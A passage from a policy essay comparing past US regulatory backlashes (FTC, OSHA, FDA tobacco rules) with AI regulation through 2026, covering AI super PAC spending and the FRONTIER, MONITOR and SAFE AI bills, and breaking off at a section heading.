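AI companies and investors also used super PACs to try to influence who would write the laws. These campaign groups may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, to which the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to *AI super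 PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

After inflation, the total is close to what industry raised against the children's advertising rule, but in 1978 nearly all the money was on one side.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", also lost. Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting her, its most on any competitive race.

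By the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But crypto groups supplied about $170 million of that $250 million, and Republicans lost many close races that year regardless of who paid for the advertisements. The results show that the spending achieved little, but not that voters punished candidates for taking the money.

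Voters were angry about the data centres that AI runs on, and Stan reports that they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks this anger helped the Democrats win control of Congress. People who object to a data centre usually worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so a senator could satisfy them without requiring safety tests for AI.

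### Calls for regulation, and the limits on Congress

Some AI companies have asked for more regulation. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who would prefer a new federal agency, object that the stockbrokers' body works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency. Without those, they argue, the AI companies would be judging their own conduct.

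McDaniel (2026) found in September, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that members of Congress had also become more willing to act. That month some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that only a weak measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance before the elections. Several stronger federal bills were pending in December.

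Trump can veto whatever the new Democratic Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), a Cato Institute analyst who favours light regulation, expects this to push Congress towards a modest law. The threat of a veto could equally lead to no law, because a Democratic Congress is unlikely to override state laws without strong federal rules, and Trump is unlikely to sign strong rules that leave state laws in place. Until one side gives way, the states will go on making most of the binding American rules for frontier AI.

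### How far the comparison with the earlier cases goes

Early AI regulation resembled the earlier cases in several ways. Biden's order stretched an old statute to cover a new technology, as the FDA had done with nicotine. The AI industry wanted a single weak national rule, as the tobacco companies had in 1965. SB 1047, like the children's advertising proposal, combined several demanding remedies and attracted opponents with different grievances.

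In the earlier cases, an agency had usually spent years on a rule before Congress or a court intervened. But when officials reversed or softened the AI measures, almost no agency had used them, except Commerce, which collected reports in 2024. The nearest precedents are the ergonomics and broadband privacy rules, which Congress cancelled before companies had to comply with their main requirements. As with ergonomics, the predictions on both sides remain untested, so nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have driven developers out of California or prevented a disaster.

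The reasons for the reversals also differed. Trump's party opposed Biden's whole programme, Newsom accepted the aim of the bill he vetoed, and Europe's standards were late. Overreach is a plausible charge against SB 1047 and the first Colorado law, which both lost the support of officials who shared their goals. Overreach explains much less about the reversal of the 2023 order, whose requirements were small.

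So far the American setbacks have also been short. The FTC took decades to return to rulemaking, and the FDA took years to win power over tobacco, whereas California had a frontier AI law a year after the veto. Part of the explanation is that Congress could restrain the FTC nationwide with one statute, while a company that defeats a bill in California still has to deal with legislators in New York and Illinois. A federal ban on state laws would therefore help the industry far more than any single veto, and it is the only measure that could make these scattered reversals as lasting as the limits Congress placed on the FTC in 1980.

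## What the cases have in common and whether overreach caused the losses

The table lists the moves that led regulators to lose a rule, a power or a planned law, with each loss counted to December 2026. It leaves out the click-to-cancel rule, which the FTC can propose again, and the European Union's AI rules, which legislators mostly postponed.

| Move | Legal basis | Who reacted | What the regulator lost | How long the loss lasted | What ended it |
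|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC cigarette warning, 1964 | Section 5 | Tobacco companies, then Congress | The rule, and control over warnings | 19 years | Congress adopted similar warnings in 1984 |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | 1966 car safety law | Drivers, then Congress | Power to require interlocks or long buzzers | 38 years for buzzers; the bar on requiring interlocks remains | A 2012 statute, for buzzers |
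| Limits on advertising to children, 1978 | Section 5, mainly unfairness | A broad business coalition, then Congress | Unfairness rules on children's advertising; simpler rulemaking | 46 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Asbestos ban, 1989 | 1976 chemicals law | Asbestos companies, then an appeals court | Most of the ban | 33 years, until the next ban | A 2016 statute |
| FDA tobacco rule, 1996 | 1938 drug law | Tobacco companies, then the Supreme Court | Authority over ordinary cigarettes | 9 years | A 2009 statute |
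| Ergonomics rule, 2000 | 1970 workplace safety law | Business groups, then a new Congress and president | The rule and any close copy | 25 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Broadband privacy rule, 2016 | Telephone law, extended to internet providers | Internet providers, then a new Congress and president | The rule and any close copy | 9 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Reporting duty for large AI models, 2023 | 1950 Defense Production Act | A new president | The duty | Nearly 2 years so far | Nothing yet |
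| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A new bill | AI companies, then the governor | The bill | 1 year | A narrower law, SB 53 |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | A new statute | xAI, the Justice Department and state legislators | The duty to prevent discrimination | 7 months so far | Nothing yet |

Congress backed the regulators over children's television, children's online privacy and the Do Not Call registry, and they lost nothing that lasted.

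Whenever a regulator regained lost legal authority, it was legislators who restored it, sometimes almost completely. The 1984 cigarette warnings were close to the FTC's 1964 text, and the FDA reissued its 1996 tobacco rule in 2010 with few changes. A proposal that Congress later adopts is hard to call extreme, though it may have come too early.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Several of the moves threatened many industries at once. The children's advertising proposal united food companies, toy makers and broadcasters against it, the ergonomics rule covered most industries, and SB 1047 alarmed both large AI companies and people who build on open models. The cigarette rule and the broadband privacy rule each threatened only one industry, but that industry had enough money and allies in Congress to get the rule overridden within about a year.

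Some remedies interfered with daily life, or would have. The interlock stopped people from starting their own cars, and a ban on commercials would have affected programmes that whole families watched. Few people would have noticed the asbestos ban or the broadband rule, but both still failed. Do Not Call affected nearly every home with a telephone and became very popular because it removed a nuisance.

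Old or doubtful legal authority explains the FDA's defeat and made Biden's reporting duty easier to attack, but it explains much less in the other cases. The court that struck down the asbestos ban agreed that the EPA could use the 1976 law against asbestos. The court that reviewed NHTSA's passive restraint rule in 1972 upheld the agency's authority and sent the rule back because its test dummy was not specified objectively enough. Courts also accepted some new uses of old statutes, as when one let the FTC police data security under Section 5.

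The ergonomics rule, the broadband rule and the AI reporting duty each ended soon after a change of political majority, but the other losses did not follow one so clearly. Democrats controlled Congress both when it created federal car safety regulation in 1966 and when it banned the interlock in 1974. They held both houses and the White House when Congress restricted the FTC in 1980. Newsom belonged to the same party as the author of the bill he vetoed. Conversely, the FTC's revised rule on children's online privacy survived the change of president in 2025.

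The agencies lost over remedies, authority and timing, despite strong evidence of danger. Judges accepted that asbestos and cigarettes killed people, and the National Academy of Sciences confirmed that heavy work injures backs and joints.

### Weingast and Moran: the committee changed

Weingast and Moran argued in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that the FTC had been following Congress all along, contrary to the usual account of its defeat, in which the agency ignored Congress until Congress reined it in. In their theory, congressional committees steer an agency without giving it orders. The committees influence its budget and appointments and can punish it with hostile hearings, so officials learn what to avoid.

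The theory is hard to test by observing Congress, because committees would hold few hearings whether the threat was effective or they were neglecting the agency. The two researchers therefore used statistics.

They measured senators' views with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives members of Congress for their votes. These scores alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They also compared the scores of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee from 1964 to 1976 with the kinds of cases the Commission brought. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases concerned the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law that its members favoured, and a smaller share concerned older laws on fur and textile labels and on protecting small businesses.

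The subcommittee then shrank from fourteen members in 1976 to six in 1977, and only two of the six had sat on it the year before. Members' average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. Pertschuk had worked for the senators who left, and he took over the Commission just as they lost control. Weingast and Moran concluded that the new members used the hearings and restrictions of 1979 to 1981 to reverse their predecessors' policy. The Commission had too many proceedings under way to adjust at once, and Weingast and Moran allowed that Pertschuk may also have been stubborn or short-sighted.

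If they are right, whether a rule counts as overreach can depend on when it is judged. Congressional committees encouraged the funeral rulemaking in the mid-1970s, but by 1979 the House was voting to stop it. An agency can do what its committee wants and still lose if the committee's members change or if the committee does not represent the rest of Congress.

The evidence is strongest for the years before the conflict, because the analysis of cases stops in 1976. It shows that the Commission's work followed the subcommittee in normal times. For the crackdown itself, the argument depends mostly on timing, which fits only loosely. In the paper's figures, the subcommittee still scored 57 in 1977, well above the Senate average, with its new members in place. Anyone who checked these scores while planning the children's advertising proceeding would have seen little cause for alarm.

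Two readers raised further objections in letters to Regulation, the magazine that had published the article. Paul Chassy, a law professor, thought the liberal scores too crude because Wendell Ford, who chaired the subcommittee from 1977, scored low but had a good record on consumer protection. Chassy also attributed the decline in small-business cases to a change of FTC chairman. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book on the Commission, pointed out that the study ignored the House. He added that the subcommittee changed in the same years that business lobbying improved and public faith in government regulation weakened.

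Weingast and Moran replied that conditions inside an agency limit what it can do but do not explain why its mix of cases changes from year to year. This is a fair defence of their statistics, but it does not answer Katzmann's point about the House, whose appropriations subcommittee attacked the Commission in 1978, more than a year before the Senate's hostile hearings.

Mueller (2024), in *The Arc of Antitrust*, tested the theory on later years. He trained a program on 520 articles and other texts to judge how strongly a speech favours strict competition enforcement, then applied it to speeches by FTC leaders. Between 1976 and 2021, control of the Senate Judiciary Committee changed parties eight times. The speeches became less favourable to intervention after Republicans took over, especially in the second and third years, but he found no significant change after Democrats did.

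Eight changes of control are a small sample, and speeches about mergers are only indirect evidence about consumer protection rules. But if the difference is real, committees can restrain the FTC more easily than they can push it to act. That would help explain why the Commission did not return to rulemaking whenever Democrats regained the Senate.

### The case against the agency

Gellhorn, by contrast, blamed the Commission itself. In his view, it repeatedly accepted sweeping proposals from its staff and narrowed them only after angering the industry. By then it had turned neutral firms, and even potential allies, into enemies.

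He pointed out that the agencies that survived the same hostile mood had adapted to it. OSHA, which had drawn ridicule for regulating ice water and toilets, dropped trivial requirements and concentrated on serious hazards such as substances that cause cancer. OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission also began to set results for companies to achieve instead of prescribing equipment or designs.

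Gellhorn acknowledged that the FTC made similar concessions, including cuts to the funeral rule, and that these did not help the agency. He blamed the children's advertising proceeding for their failure.

The Commission also finished little of what it started. In *Rules Without Reason*, Muris counted nineteen major rulemakings begun between 1975 and 1978. By 1982 only five had produced final rules, and courts had sent two of those back. One rule, on vocational schools, took five years, and a federal appeals court overturned it in December 1979, partly because the Commission had not defined the unfair practices specifically enough. Muris helped run the Commission that abandoned many of these projects, so he had reason to judge them harshly, but the court rulings do not depend on his opinion.

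The Commission's conduct best explains why it fared worse than OSHA and why critics of every kind cited the children's proceeding. The change in Congress best explains why Congress also restricted the Commission's work on insurance, funerals and a trademark case. It also explains the timing of the backlash, since the Commission was already starting about one rulemaking a month in 1975 and 1976, yet members of Congress were still complaining in 1977 that it moved too slowly. If the old subcommittee had remained, the children's proposal would probably have led to angry hearings and a quiet retreat, not a new statute.

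Congress does not explain all of the Commission's later inaction, either. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission*, by Beales and Muris, describes a backlash that threatened the Commission's existence but left its authority "largely intact". Beales and Muris think the Commission had gone much too far, so they had no motive to play down the punishment. Their description fits Walters's argument that the Commission's new leaders, more than the law, ended its rulemaking.

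### When policies provoke a backlash

Patashnik, whose *Countermobilization* names overreach as one of several causes of backlash, also asks what opponents need in order to act on their anger. According to a 2025 review of the book by the political scientist Mallory SoRelle, Patashnik requires three conditions to coincide:

- **motives**, which usually come from the policy itself, when people think it will cost them something substantial
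- **means**, such as money, members and organisation
- **opportunities**, such as a sympathetic committee, court or governor.

The theory explains some differences between the cases better than overreach does. Employers had the motive and the money to fight an ergonomics rule throughout the 1990s. They could delay it with appropriations riders, but they could not defeat it until the White House changed hands. In 1980 funeral directors had a strong motive and considerable local influence, but other businesses had little interest in defending them, and most of the rule regulating them survived. Telemarketers won in court in 2003, but Congress undid their victory two days later.

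These opponents would also have fought a modest rule if it had hurt them enough. Overreach is therefore only one way to give people a motive to fight, and people achieve little with a motive alone.

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, also tried to measure how common backlash has been by collecting 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word in connection with domestic policy. The years with the most articles were 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles mostly concerned civil rights. By the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and many other issues, and the vast majority of the backlashes were conservative.

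Patashnik attributes the spread to polarised parties, rapid cultural change and the growth of government into more areas of life. The count depends on journalists' use of a single word, which may have become more fashionable. None of the five years with the highest counts fell in the 1970s, when Congress banned the interlock and turned against the FTC, so the measure may miss the kind of fight regulators have most reason to fear.

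SoRelle praises the book but doubts its broad definition. She suggests that an industry lobbying against a costly rule is engaged in ordinary politics, and that the term might be more useful if it covered only people who feel they are losing status. Few of the losses in the table would then qualify, since tobacco companies and internet providers were protecting their revenue. The closest fit is the "national nanny" charge, a warning to parents that officials wanted to take over their role.

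### Did rulemaking slow down everywhere?

The FTC's long silence may not be a result of its own overreach if every agency slowed down after 1980. Many legal scholars believe this happened and call the process ossification. They argue that courts, Congress and the White House added so many steps to rulemaking that agencies now take years to finish a rule or avoid making rules at all.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the number and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found only weak evidence of ossification. An earlier article by the same researchers, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules and finished them fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although the effect weakened, and might reverse,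 for proposals that had been pending a long time.

A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found almost no relationship between White House review and the time a rule took. The essay explains that case studies mislead on this question because outsiders may blame the White House for delays that occurred because officials disagreed with one another or could not settle on a policy.

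The opposing case relies more on experience. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to Yackee and Yackee, cites the many specialists on particular agencies who consider the delays a serious problem. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* answers that vivid examples, such as a worker safety rule that spent three years in White House review, are weak evidence about the government as a whole.

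Both sides may be partly right, because a count of rules gives a routine update the same weight as an ambitious new standard. NHTSA issued many rules after 2000, but most required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. An agency can therefore keep issuing many rules long after it has stopped attempting difficult ones.

The averages show that the FTC was unusual. Other agencies kept making rules through the 1980s and 1990s, while the FTC nearly stopped. Its decline in rulemaking therefore needs an explanation specific to the agency, such as its leaders, its special procedure or the memory of 1980. The Johnson article on ossification points out that scholars often supported the general theory with old studies of just two agencies, OSHA and the FTC. The FTC is a poor guide to the rest of the government because most agencies do not share its procedure.

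### The cases that are missing

The table includes these cases because a backlash occurred, so they help explain how backlash works but are poor evidence of how often ambition leads to it. If fifty regulators attempted something bold and five suffered a famous defeat, someone who studied only those five would find boldness in every case and might conclude that it leads to defeat, even though the other 45 avoided such a defeat.

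Some bold moves succeeded. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole ordered passive restraints in new cars, a decade after the interlock, and the requirement lasted. That year the FTC also banned several harsh terms in consumer loans, and a court upheld the rule. The Commission's 2022 notice on commercial surveillance covered nearly every business with a website, and although it produced no rule, Congress did not punish the agency for it.

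Patashnik guards against this problem by including policies that might have provoked a backlash but did not, such as the rescue of failed savings banks in the 1980s. A similar study of regulators would have to start with a list of ambitious proposals, chosen before anyone looked at what happened to them.

The outcomes also depended on the period. Pertschuk estimated that Congress in late 1979 would have passed almost any regulatory reform, whatever the FTC did. The Congressional Review Act has become much easier to use against ordinary rules since 2001. That year the new Congress could have cancelled any rule that agencies had finished since the previous summer, and it cancelled only the ergonomics rule, which suggests that the rule had aroused exceptional opposition. Congress cancelled many more rules after the changes of president in 2017 and 2025, so a cancellation now depends more on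 who won the election than on the rule itself.

Ten cases are too few to separate these influences. The ergonomics rule was expensive, affected a huge number of employers, included a legally doubtful provision on pay and arrived just before a change of president. Any one of these might have defeated it, and no other rule had all but one of these features, which would have helped isolate the effect of the missing one.

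The record also omits agencies that hold back. Patashnik writes that the threat of a backlash can make policymakers timid, but if nobody proposes a rule, there is no defeat to study. The FDA left ordinary cigarettes alone for eight decades. Congress never cut the agency's powers for this, and those decades would not appear on any list of regulatory failures.

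## In what order an AI safety regulator should act

The defeats suggest some rules for the order in which an AI safety regulator should act. It should get express authority from Congress first, and gather information before it imposes duties. It should begin with one narrow and popular remedy, add others separately, and apply the strictest only when stated conditions are met. It should avoid finishing regulations at the end of a presidency, and it should keep Congress informed throughout. Each rule fits some of the cases but not others. The main argument against the rules is that following all of them takes time.

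### Authority and information

Express authority helps an agency mainly in court. The FDA lost its tobacco case without it, and under the major questions doctrine judges have since demanded clearer authority. But express authority does not stop Congress from overturning a rule. OSHA had clear power to write workplace safety rules when Congress cancelled its ergonomics rule, and NHTSA had clear power over car equipment when Congress barred it from requiring seat-belt interlocks.

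In 2026 the federal government intervened in the release of AI models without waiting for authority over AI. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave its newest models only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration then cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No statute requires such approval. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It is quick, but companies cannot predict it and a new president can abandon it in a day.

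The children's privacy law is the best precedent for gathering information first. But the same approach failed for adults' privacy in 2000, and opponents of the ergonomics rule used a scientific review as a reason for delay.

A deadline makes it harder to use research that way. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligent AI, points out in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that Congress would have to receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and that the plan could include licensing or a new agency. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan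 moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

### One remedy at a time

The Funeral Rule, the Do Not Call registry and the ban on impersonation scams all had narrow purposes and survived. A narrow rule can still fail if it threatens a rich industry, as the FTC's 1964 cigarette rule did.

Starting with a narrow rule has limited benefits for an AI regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and any serious duty would affect most of them. A narrow rule would mainly avoid opposition from other groups, such as universities, start-ups and people who build on open models. California's SB 53 does this by exempting smaller developers.

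Westen's warning against bundling remedies applies more to an agency's rules than to statutes, because legislators often need a bundle to get a majority. In 1974 Congress combined the ban on interlocks with stronger recall powers. In 2016 Democrats got a workable chemicals law by accepting limits on the states. A regulator can issue its rules separately, which also makes them harder to cancel under the Congressional Review Act. But if it asks Congress for one power at a time, it has to get a new law passed for each.

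The best-known theory of gradual enforcement also supports granting the powers together. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a pyramid of responses. At the base is persuasion, which the regulator uses far more often than anything else. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil fines and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking a company's licence. Companies respond to persuasion because they know the regulator can impose harsher measures.

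The pyramid is a theory about the order in which a regulator uses its powers, which need not be the order in which Congress grants them. If Congress granted the gentlest powers first, the agency would spend its first years asking for cooperation with little to back up its requests. The FTC has long had this problem under Section 5. The pyramid also assumes that a company will have a second chance, which suits late paperwork better than a release that might help someone build a biological weapon.

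### Triggers for stricter duties

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises by developers that if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, they will delay it until specified protections are in place. For example, a developer could promise to have strong safeguards against misuse and theft before it releases a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A legislature can make such a promise legally binding.

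Triggers reduce opposition because a company that thinks its models are harmless can expect never to meet the condition. They also let legislators agree on a response before they agree on how likely the danger is. The nearest precedent in car safety is Elizabeth Dole's 1984 offer to drop the passive restraint requirement if enough states required seat belt use, which led automakers to lobby for belt laws.

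Anyone could check Dole's condition by reading state laws and population figures. It is much harder to establish that a model can help a novice make a weapon, and the developer may be the only one with enough access to test it. Triggers based on computing power are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by two members of Congress in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so it would have to go back to Congress if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

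### The calendar and the committees

Rules that agencies finish after about the summer of 2028 will be at risk under the Congressional Review Act. An agency can avoid that risk only if it can finish a rule quickly. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can also replace commissioners who are writing a rule he dislikes. Avoiding the end of a term is prudent, but it doesn't guarantee that a rule will survive, and a late rule won't necessarily be overturned. The FTC's revised children's privacy rule came days before a change of president and survived.

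Keeping Congress informed takes little effort, and Pertschuk regretted starting so late, but it would not have saved every rule. After ten years of hearings and riders, members of Congress knew a great deal about OSHA's plans for ergonomics, and they cancelled the rule anyway. Watching who is on the committees may be more useful, because a regulator that reports to sympathetic members in one Congress may face different ones two years later.

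### The case for acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The cautious order of steps gives a regulator time to learn about the harm, but it also lets the technology become harder to change.

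A regulator can lose public support by waiting. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to attack computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident, two representatives proposed letting the government order AI companies to shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

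Drafting AI bills quickly has not yet produced a law. None of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. A hurried law can also be weak. Congress reacted quickly to the FTC's cigarette rule, and the mild law it passed in 1965 kept stronger warnings off packs for years. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would force through a bill of their choosing after the elections.

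Delay also gives an industry time to grow. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves. This is plausible, because a company with a billion users has more money and more allies than it had at the start. Yet delay does not always help industry, since Philip Morris and the chemical companies eventually came to support federal regulation.

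The argument from irreversible harm is more persuasive. No ban could help people who had already breathed in asbestos. Open AI models pose a similar problem, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It can still correct a chatbot that runs on its own computers, much as Tesla fixed Autopilot with a software update.

No earlier subject of regulation has changed as fast as AI. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the small, weakly defended practice network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, though it had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Models went from beating the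 easiest network to beating the hardest in about eight months, while the FTC took more than five years on average to make a rule under Section 18.

The speed also counts against detailed early rules, which may be out of date before they take effect. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes private verification of AI models, told Capitol Releases, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that means a regulator can take its time over duties such as the format of a safety plan, but it needs from the beginning the power to stop an irreversible step.

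### The federal proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress in early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what the regulator would do first.

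The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the cautious order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the July version. Within 180 days, the regulator would have to set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, write rules for licensing private verifiers and open a confidential channel for incident reports. Developers would then have 72 hours to report a serious incident. After a year, large developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. The largest would also need continuing checks by a licensed verifier, starting a year after the first verifier was ready to work.

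The bill's strongest power has no such waiting period. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive every order. This is a good design because the regulator would have its strongest power from the start, with limits that should reassure a judge. It could also write its rules by the ordinary procedure, without the extra steps that Section 18 imposes on the FTC.

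The bill is weaker on staffing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the new office's duties, from licensing verifiers to reviewing every incident report. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argued that the testing requirement in an earlier federal blueprint would bind companies only as far as the agency had the staff to keep up with new models. The cyberattack reporting law of 2022 is a warning, because the agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

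Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI, but the new one does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may not have signed on because the revision drops preemption, which many Republicans wanted in return for federal rules.

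Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would begin near the other end of the scale, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though critics would call it the boldest first step available. A published standard and a right of appeal would improve on private negotiations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, before a consensus formed around published safety plans. The act's supporters would have to persuade Trump to sign a bill limiting a power that he now uses without limits.

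The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or what goes into developing it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes her calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

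Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay also carries a political risk. If the bill became law on 20 July 2027, most of its measures would start on 20 January 2029, the day the next president takes office, and Commerce would probably still be finishing some of the rules while Congress could cancel them. Congress could avoid much of this by writing the main duties into the statute and requiring incident reports at once, since companies already send similar reports to California.

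In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is a conditional duty of the kind Karnofsky described, because it applies only to a company that has made such a model. It is short enough to be politically plausible, though it is unclear how much testing anyone could finish in that time.

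Legislators have reason to wait for the bill text. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it could prevent stronger rules later. The November outline is considerably stricter than Hashim's judgement of the draft would suggest, so it matters whether Anthropic lobbies for the outline or the draft.

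### Five powers at once

Suppose Congress creates a regulator and gives it five powers. Each has different opponents and raises a different question in court:

| Power | Who would oppose it | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Few developers, since some states already require reports | Does the rule define an incident clearly enough for a company to obey it? |
| Outside testing | Developers worried about cost and trade secrets | Do the tests measure the danger, and does the government supervise the testers? |
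| Inspectors inside companies | The same developers, more strongly | Do the inspectors need a warrant? |
| Approval before release | Most developers, people who publish open models, free speech groups | Did Congress clearly grant this power, and does the regulator apply a stated standard? |
| Limits on training | All of these, plus chipmakers and officials worried about China | Would a milder control have been enough? |

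Testing already faces opposition. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The court's question about supervision comes from finance. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that federal courts have tied the legitimacy of the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body to its supervision by a government agency. The question about warrants comes from *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that OSHA needed a warrant to inspect a business that refused entry. The Court allows warrantless inspections in some industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing, but AI has no such history.

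If the regulator put all five powers into one rule, companies that would accept incident reporting would still fight the rule because of the training limits, and chipmakers would pay for part of the campaign against it. A single resolution under the Congressional Review Act could then cancel everything, including the reporting requirement that hardly anyone opposed, and would bar a similar rule afterwards.

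A regulator that introduced limits on the same day as reporting and testing would also struggle to defend the limits in court. Judges would ask whether reporting and testing alone could have controlled the danger, and the regulator would have no results from either. The EPA lost its asbestos ban partly because it had not shown that less restrictive rules would be inadequate.

The advantage of a combined launch is that the whole system is in place before the next dangerous model. The public might also like it more than the industry does. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI. If that mood lasts, training limits could be the popular remedy, and a regulator that began with paperwork would waste that support. But polls are better at measuring whether people agree with a policy than how much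 effort they will make to support it, as Pertschuk found with the funeral rule.

### The same powers in stages

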